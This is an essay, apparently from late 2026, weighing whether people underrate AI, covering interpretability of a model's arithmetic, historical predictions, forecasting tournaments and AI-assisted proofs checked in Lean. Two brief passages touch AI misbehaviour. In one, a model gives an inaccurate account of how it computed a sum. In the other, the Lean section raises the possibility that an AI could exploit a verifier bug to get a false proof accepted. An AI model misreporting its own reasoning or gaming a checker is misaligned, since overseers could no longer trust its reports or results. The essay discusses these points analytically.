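Suppose a lookup table, a calculator and a pupil all give the right answer to 36 + 59. The table has 10,000 entries, one for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. It fails at 100 + 1, and would need 10⁴⁰ entries to cover numbers of up to 20 digits. The calculator converts the numbers to binary, adds them and converts the result back. The pupil adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1 and adds the tens. The calculator's method is as unfamiliar to most people as the table's, but like the pupil, it can work out sums without having the answers stored.

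The pupil relies on memory too, because she has learned the hundred sums of two single digits by heart. A method can therefore contain a lookup table and still be general, if the rest of it can apply the table to new cases.

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that models should be judged against humans, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start, but that a model's version of an ability shouldn't have to resemble the human one to count.

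### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. They worked out which features influenced which, then tested the results by suppressing or replacing features in the real model. The model used two paths at once:

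1. Some features registered roughly how large the numbers were, and led to others for a total near 92.
2. Other features registered that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. These activated a feature that worked like an entry in a table of one-digit sums, for a total ending in 5.
3. The two results together gave 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The trace shows no sign that the model had used that method. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence, whether the account makes the model sound clever or simple.

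The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts with no obvious sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This would be hard to explain if the model had merely memorised the reference.

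But the evidence is narrow. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. Their substitute model matches the real one imperfectly and doesn't explain how information moves from one word to another. They also don't know how the model recognises that a journal reference calls for addition. Other researchers describe arithmetic in other models differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that models do simple sums digit by digit, and that there is still no unified account. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through a model's own neurons, which may make a substitute unnecessary.

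### Memory and calculation in the same model

Haiku's addition combines a memorised table with a calculation, and researchers have found similar mixtures elsewhere. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that it reached this answer partly through an internal step for Texas. When they replaced Texas with California in that step, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also found an active shortcut that led straight from Dallas to Austin.

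Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised material from OLMo-2 7B, an open model. They reasoned that changing a part of the weights that many kinds of text depend on would make predictions worse overall, while changing a part that serves a few memorised passages would hardly affect the average. They removed parts of the second kind. The model then recited much less of its training text, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. It became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

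This suggests that arithmetic in OLMo-2 depends on specialised parts of the network that, like a table of one-digit sums, do little else. It doesn't show that the model had memorised each sum. Even the circuits for memorising and generalising can overlap. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the models it studied memorised wrong answers in their training data by building on the circuits they used to work out right ones. Evidence that a model has memorised a great deal therefore doesn't rule out that it can calculate, or vice versa.

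### Belief without consciousness

Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, conclude that neither the origin argument nor the robustness argument is decisive, and defend a view they call "modest inflationism". On this view, people may ascribe a mental state to a language model if, on some plausible account, having that state doesn't require much. Their main example is belief. On one account, believing something means having an internal representation of it that helps cause one's behaviour in the right way, and a system could have that without feeling anything. Consciousness requires much more, so they don't think people's willingness to ascribe it to chatbots is enough to justify doing so.

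They acknowledge that the undemanding account of belief may be wrong, but say that a model that satisfies it would still have a real but leaner kind of mental state. A sceptic is unlikely to grant that. They also treat the way people talk about chatbots as evidence of what "belief" covers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that better conversation may strengthen the ELIZA effect. This is a serious objection to relying on how people talk, but it has less force when researchers can alter a representation and see the answer change, as they did with Texas and California. Even so, one can accept that result without calling the representation a belief.

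### Six misconceptions

Lin thinks that slogans about language models mislead people in both directions, usually by taking something true and treating it as the whole story.

| Popular idea | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete or stochastic parrots | Their first training is to predict the next word | Later training and tools change what the system can do |
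| They give the average of the internet | They learn which continuations are likely | Bland answers mostly come from settings and product choices |
| They just memorise their training data | They sometimes copy passages word for word | Most of their output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Their weights don't change during a chat | The product may store information separately and add it to later prompts |
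| Later training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the weights themselves |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a humanlike mind | Skill at a task doesn't prove that a system has feelings, and a lack of feelings doesn't cancel the skill |

The first three ideas mostly lead people to underrate models, while the last includes a mistake in each direction. Lin finds traces of these ideas in official rules, such as those of the publisher Sage and the Association for Psychological Science, which tell authors that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin would rather they said which tasks they meant and how reliably a system does them. Lin doesn't count how often people make each mistake, and also cites research showing that computer scientists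 increasingly describe their systems in human terms. The list therefore doesn't establish that underrating is the more common error.

Lin advises judging the whole system in the setting where people will use it. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctors and the AI first made separate assessments, and the AI then combined them. These doctors were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

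## Past verdicts and forecasts compared with what happened

If people habitually underrate AI, most of their past mistakes should be underestimates. One way to check is to see how famous verdicts turned out. A more reliable way is to score forecasts that people recorded before they knew the answer. For each verdict, it matters whether the critic was wrong about the task itself or only disagreed about what success at it would mean.

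### Dreyfus and the chess program

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". This was a fair description of the programs he knew about, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. In a popular story, his claim becomes that computers can't play chess, and he then loses to one. *MacHack Attack*, a retelling on a chess website, turns the 1960 defeat into a claim by Dreyfus that no program could beat a ten-year-old.

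Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat Hubert Dreyfus at chess. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) dates the game to 1967. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, says he had the pleasure of arranging the match. A newsletter then printed the moves, with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of the field, not making a prediction.

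Dreyfus was right about that sentence, but his paper did contain a prediction. He classed chess and Go among the activities that digital computers could manage only to a small extent. Whether a chess piece is in danger, for example, depends on the rest of the position. Dreyfus argued that a program with a simple definition of danger would play crudely, while one that tried to take everything into account would go round in circles and be unable to play at all. He said significant progress would need "computers of an entirely different sort". In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) kept a passage from an earlier edition saying that Mac Hack had stopped improving, as one would expect given the limits of digital computers. In 1997, Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat Kasparov.

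Dreyfus was wrong about the task, but he was right to doubt that researchers could produce common sense by writing down facts and rules. Today's language models learn from examples instead, although they still run on digital computers. Papert's best objection was that nobody could tell what would count as "significant" progress. If a program that played respectable tournament chess didn't count, then Dreyfus was only denying that computers would play better than most people.

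### Hofstadter changes his mind about chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would be able to beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis writes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events have thoroughly disproved this. When somebody asked Kasparov in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied "No way", according to Scientific American (1990). The computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

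In February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in a New York Times report, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now believed that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He is a real example of the sceptic Aaronson complains about, who sets a standard and drops it once a machine meets it. But he admitted the change and gave a sensible reason, that Deep Blue had shown another way to play.

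He then said that music and literature differed from chess because they require a soul, and that he would find it terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level. In 2023, after language models had begun to write well, he said publicly that they had shaken some of his core beliefs about minds and machines, rather than simply moving the standard again.

Other people were unimpressed by Deep Blue but did not misjudge what it could do. The philosopher John Searle told the New York Times that chess is mathematically trivial, because every position has a best move. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* called the machine an intellectual milestone but said it had no more of a mind than a flowerpot.

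### Expectations for Go

When the New York Times asked what the next test might be, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo suggested the board game Go, which has far more possible positions than chess and which the best programs played poorly. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the paper that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. Programs then improved a good deal, but in 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest, still guessed that beating a top professional would take another ten years.

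Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Hut and Coulom were both wrong about the task. Coulom's mistake is more interesting because he knew the programs extremely well and was forecasting the near future. AlphaGo succeeded because its neural networks had learned which moves were worth considering, so it had to search far fewer.

### Common sense and pronouns

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd tests of pronouns in 2010. He wrote the sentences in pairs, so that changing one word changed what the pronoun referred to. If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is "too large", "it" is the trophy, but if the sentence ends with "too small", "it" is the suitcase. A program that always chose the nearest noun would be right exactly half the time. Levesque and his collaborators thought a program would need common sense to do much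 better.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance at a competition in 2016. In May 2019 a program reached 72.5% on the standard set of sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's creators and Gary Marcus, concluded that success on the test didn't show common sense after all.

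Some people had said the same thing years before, even though it looks like moving the goalposts. In February 2011, Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the test would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. The following year Craig Boutilier, another AI researcher, asked the creators whether passing the test would be enough to convince them that a program was intelligent.

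The creators had also found it hard to check their own sentences. They had meant to exclude any sentence that a program could solve by noticing which words often appear together, but it wasn't clear which texts to count the words in. Also, developers had trained the successful programs on this specific kind of problem. The revised verdict is therefore reasonable for the programs of 2019, though it doesn't show that later models lack common sense. The creators were wrong to think the test was far beyond the technology of the day, and they overestimated what passing it would prove.

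### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. That August, Marcus and Davis (2020) published examples of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, under a subtitle saying that it "has no idea what it's talking about". In one example, the prompt described someone who accidentally adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker dead.

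Gary Marcus's examples of language model errors were real, but later models could handle many of them. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 gave correct responses to a selection of the same prompts. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Marcus listed easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 could solve most of them; he then listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 could solve most of those. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes this as a cycle in which critics say a task requires true intelligence until a bigger "pattern-matcher" does it. Marcus cheerfully admits to having a "shtick" in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*.

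The reruns are less decisive than they look, because the original prompts were public and GPT-4 may have seen them, along with discussions of the right answers, during training. Ruling this out would require new problems of the same kind. Marcus also argued more broadly that more data wouldn't make such systems trustworthy. In August 2025, he reported in *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules of chess. He was right about GPT-3 and has often been right about reliability. But he had called GPT-2's failures a clear sign that it was time to invest in different approaches, and a larger model of the same kind then fixed most of them.

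### Simon and the first optimists

Examples of people who expected too much are just as easy to find. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. When the New York Times asked him about it in 1996, Simon said he had expected programs to succeed by choosing carefully which moves to consider, and hadn't realised that they would rely mostly on brute force.

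In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 computers could do very little of that work. In December 2026 they still can't do all of it, though they do some kinds of mathematics and programming better than almost anyone. Simon was broadly right about where the technology was heading, but his dates would have badly misled anyone who planned a career or a budget around them.

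Other researchers were just as confident. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted several distinguished computer scientists who expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to fifteen years, and one at genius level a few months after that. Disappointment with such promises was part of the background to Britain's critical Lighthill report of 1973.

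Some people also overrated machines that already existed. In October 1968 Donald Michie, the leading AI researcher in Britain, wrote that "today machines can play chess at championship level", although the chess program Mac Hack had won only a few tournament games. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a program for a geometry proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus pointed out that historians attribute it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. These are clearer cases of overrating than Simon's forecasts, because Michie and Ashby were describing what programs had already done. However, Dreyfus collected these examples to attack the field, and Papert complained that he had treated Simon in particular very unfairly.

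### Radiologists and driverless cars

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still depend on radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

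This defence is partly fair. AI can match or beat radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting a particular abnormality in a scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, perform procedures and discuss the results with other doctors. Hinton advised against training people for the whole job, so he was wrong about more than timing. If medical schools had followed his advice, there would now be a serious shortage of radiologists.

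Promises about driverless cars failed in a similar way. In a 2015 talk Chris Urmson, who ran Google's driverless-car project, said his elder son, who was 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and his team was determined that this wouldn't happen. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to several other American cities. But the service took much longer to arrive than Waymo's founders expected, and nearly all cars still need a driver. Urmson and Musk were wrong about how soon a car would cope with almost every situation on the road. A car that handles 99% of junctions safely is impressive, but it still isn't safe enough to drive alone.

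### Why chosen examples can't show a bias

Either list could easily be longer. Suppose people have made 1,000 public forecasts about AI, of which 300 were too low and 300 were too high. A writer could pick out ten foolish forecasts by sceptics or ten by optimists, and could still do so if 500 had been too low and 100 too high. Ten good examples are therefore almost no evidence of which mistake is more common.

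The wording of a prediction also affects whether people notice that it was wrong. "A computer will never do this" can be proved false at any time but can never be proved true, while "A computer will do this within ten years" is easy to check after ten years. When progress is rapid, people will keep citing old uses of "never", and recent promises with distant deadlines can't yet be checked. Failed promises are much more noticeable when progress is slow, as it was in the 1970s. People also tend to embellish a good story as they repeat it, as happened with the one about Dreyfus and the ten-year-old.

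A fair count needs questions that somebody chose before the answers were known, with every answer scored, including the boring ones.

### The 2021 forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group organised a forecasting contest with a prize pool of $5,000 for each of four tests. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each test by the end of June in each of the next four years, assigning probabilities to a range of possible scores. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*.

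The biggest surprise was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a test of understanding videos, but somewhat slower on the fourth test, which measures whether a system can still recognise images after someone has altered them to fool it.

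The forecasters had some excuse, because the website limited how wide a range they could give and the record MATH score came out on the day of the deadline. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, and the limit on range didn't apply to it. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

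MATH scores also started so low that the forecast could hardly have been much too high. With no progress at all, it would have been about six points too high, but it could have been as much as 87 points too low. A single large underestimate on such a test is therefore weak evidence of bias. The probabilities the forecasters assigned are better evidence, because they had considered both the MATH and MMLU results very unlikely.

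The forecasters had been more optimistic than Steinhardt, who found their median prediction of 52% on MATH in 2025 surprisingly high. By 2025 the best models were scoring about 97% on a sample of 500 of the problems. Steinhardt suspects that the typical AI researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, since he usually expects faster progress than his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But he admits that his suspicion is only an educated guess, because nobody had recorded the researchers' predictions.

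Forecasters can learn from such surprises. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the second year's MATH result fell within the range the contest's forecasters had given. The MMLU result was again far outside their range for that test, and Steinhardt had warned in advance that their MMLU forecast was too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger study in which 169 people predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants tried to persuade one another before giving their final answers.

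By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. QuALITY is a test of answering questions about long passages. The last outcome is reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

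| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time, though the two groups were nearly equally accurate across all the short-term questions. The superforecasters may have done worse on these four because of their usual method. People who forecast well in politics or economics learn that dramatic changes are rare and that predicting more of the same often works. Indeed, individual participants in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend.

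The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, so we can't explain their low AI forecasts by saying that forecasters always underestimate new inventions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed.

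These results are good evidence that well-informed people underestimated progress on AI tests between 2021 and 2025, but weaker evidence of a permanent habit of underestimating it. Two of the four tests in the tournament had already appeared in Steinhardt's contest, and much the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so counting every question as a separate confirmation would exaggerate the evidence. A low forecast also does not show that the forecaster was dismissing abilities the systems already had.

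### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, in the first of several surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The median estimate for writing a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT could do this by the end of 2022. The median estimate for proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish was in the 2060s, about 40 years too late.

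The researchers sometimes expected too much. They thought a robot would probably be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could. The successes that came sooner than they expected were mostly in writing and mathematics, while folding laundry involves handling physical objects.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 2,778 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. The 13-year revision suggests that researchers thought they had been underestimating progress, but nobody knows yet which date is closer. Researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, gave a median of 2116. Because this small change in wording moved the median by almost 70 years, neither date deserves much weight.

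### Effects outside the tests

The few properly scored forecasts of AI's real-world effects have more often been too high than too low. One of the best examples is a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Before the trial, economists predicted that AI would cut task time by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the developers themselves predicted 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them time.

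The trial shows that experts can overestimate how much a system will help people at work, even while others underestimate its test scores. But it was small and the tools are now out of date, so we can't use it to judge whether AI slows developers down today. The failed predictions about radiologists and driverless cars also overestimated AI, but Musk had a product to sell, and these are only selected examples.

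Progress on tests may run ahead of forecasts while economic change runs behind them because people need time to put AI to use. A benchmark fixes the task, supplies the information and checks the answer, whereas somebody who wants to use AI at work has to find suitable tasks, notice its mistakes and perhaps change how a whole office operates. Laws and insurance can add further delays. We would need many more scored forecasts of economic effects to be confident that this is a general pattern.

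The Forecasting Research Institute has announced that it will track a panel of experts' predictions about AI over time, which could show whether the experts correct themselves after a surprise. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

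Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where success is unusually easy to check.

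In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. It is too early to tell whether Erdil's dates are another underestimate or Patel has overestimated AI progress, as Simon did, but by less.

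## Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is a good test of whether people underrate AI because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Someone who thinks language models only imitate reasoning can still check a model's proof. If nobody had solved the problem before, the model can't have copied the solution, although it may have reused other people's methods.

Computers can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI writes out every step of a proof, and a program called the kernel rejects the proof unless each step follows logically. But Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, and novelty was the problem with the best-known claim about AI mathematics in 2025.

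### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which of them are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom had marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

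Weil had overrated GPT-5 by mistaking a search of the literature for original research. Checking the proofs wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because a proof can be valid without being new. GPT-5 did show a useful ability, since it found papers that an expert on these problems had missed. The episode was a good reason to ask whether later results were new, but not to assume that they weren't.

### From May to December 2026

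In May 2026, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, with the speed at some point growing without limit. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid, which the official wording of the problem allows. Its agents took 88 hours, but Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, stresses the human research that came first. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, had just described similar results that Levent Alpöge and Tristan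 Buckmaster had obtained for related equations, building on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the results came from a single prompt. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that month, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

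On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by treating each whole number *x* as if it had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. The gap of 129 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. If the hypothesis is true, the gap never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts to.

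An equivalent version is that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line. One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved that none of these points is more than 3/8 away from the line. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a fluid can break down even without an external force.

On 4 December OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if someone can match their points continuously in both directions. Smoothness is a stricter requirement, which the matching may not meet. The conjecture said that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes one counterexample,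 which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

Very few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that it had been in the 2040s as late as July. Many people on the site don't keep their forecasts up to date, so these figures partly reflect much older views. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters actually expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035, but not close to 2026.

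Experts and AI systems were wrong too. According to Häggström, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day window, it put the chance of success at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude's error is more likely to have come from the problem's age than from a reluctance to give machines credit. The problem had been open for more than 160 years, which normally makes a solution in the next few weeks unlikely.

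Some sceptical comments are more defensible than they first appear. In August, after Claude had found a new result about the zeros, the number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from its approaches to the hypothesis itself. Alpöge's proof came only three months later but took a different approach, so Maynard may well have been right about the approaches he was discussing.

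The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of ability than most of the year's other results because people had named it in advance. When a company announces the problems its model has solved, outsiders can't easily tell whether those problems happened to suit AI. But in 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet".

People may have overcorrected since then. Within about a week of the proof, the prediction-market odds of someone settling P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

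### Five objections and when people made them

Critics found reasons to discount these results. Jesse Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) describes how one critic's claim that the Riemann proof was wrong spread online. Gary Marcus argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that the proof depended on a human and on special features of mathematics. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede had already argued that a proof must be intelligible. Even earlier, the former research mathematician David Bessis had written in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that theorems were never the point.

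| Objection | When the critic made it |
|---|---|
| The Riemann proof is wrong | 20 November 2026, the day of the announcement |
| A human did the essential part | 22 November 2026, two days after it |
| AI succeeds only where answers are easy to check | 2024, by Marcus's account, and again on 22 November 2026 |
| A proof must be intelligible | 12 September 2026, after Navier–Stokes but before Riemann |
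| Theorems were never the point | 21 April 2026, before any of these results |

The dates matter because Aaronson's charge of shifting standards doesn't apply to someone who held the same view before AI succeeded. Someone who first raises an objection afterwards may still be right, but the objection can't show that they expected the success.

### The attempt to debunk the Riemann proof

On the day Alpöge released the proof, a critic who describes herself as a physics graduate student claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in it. Several accounts with more than 150,000 followers shared the claim, and Singal says Marcus helped amplify it. In his own essay of 22 November, however, Marcus accepted that the hypothesis had apparently been proved and called the news "truly, genuinely amazing".

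Caution was reasonable on the first day. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and written versions were more than 250,000 pages long. Aaronson noted that bugs in Lean's kernel had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a flaw. But he saw no sign of this and bet that the proof would stand. He wrote that none of the AI results with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, whereas several without one had.

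The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean, and its contributors ruled out four specific ways in which the proof could have failed:

1. The formal statement might not express the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had used the one already in Mathlib, which experts had carefully vetted.
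2. The code might not compile. Dozens of people compiled it successfully.
3. The code might prove a different theorem, for instance because someone had altered a definition. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the statement in Mathlib.
4. The kernel might contain a bug. Several other checkers, some by outside programmers, also accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

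According to Torres, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the same four questions eight days before the announcement, so nobody devised these checks to favour Alpöge. After the checks, a critic needed to say which of them had gone wrong and how. The woman who had claimed to find a flaw insisted on 23 November that the code did not prove the hypothesis, but the experts' verdict stands.

A Lean check doesn't guarantee that any written explanation that comes with it is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match its Lean version. A mathematician could therefore find a real mistake in the text even though the theorem is true. The same is true of OpenAI's October papers, only about 45% of which came with Lean code, according to Buzzard's website.

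### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Marcus argues that AI couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, because Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided it for months. Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives Claude more credit. Alpöge says he had Claude combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and led it to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He credits Claude with dozens of astonishing contributions, including a choice for the length of a chain of operations central to the argument.

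The two accounts agree that Alpöge chose the direction and that he didn't just type in the problem and wait. They differ on who made the later advances, and Alpöge is better placed to know because he was there. His employer benefits when he praises Claude, but he also gave away credit for the most famous result in his field. The record of his conversations with Claude would be better evidence than anyone's summary.

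Marcus reasonably concludes that the proof doesn't show AI can manage without expert mathematicians. But a system that needs guidance can still do difficult mathematics, just as a doctoral student can under a supervisor. Marcus's objection also doesn't fit other results from the year. Anthropic says the human who worked with Claude on the zeros in August mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, had 60 copies of itself check its approaches, and downloaded 54 papers to make sure its finding was new.

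### Mathematics and other fields

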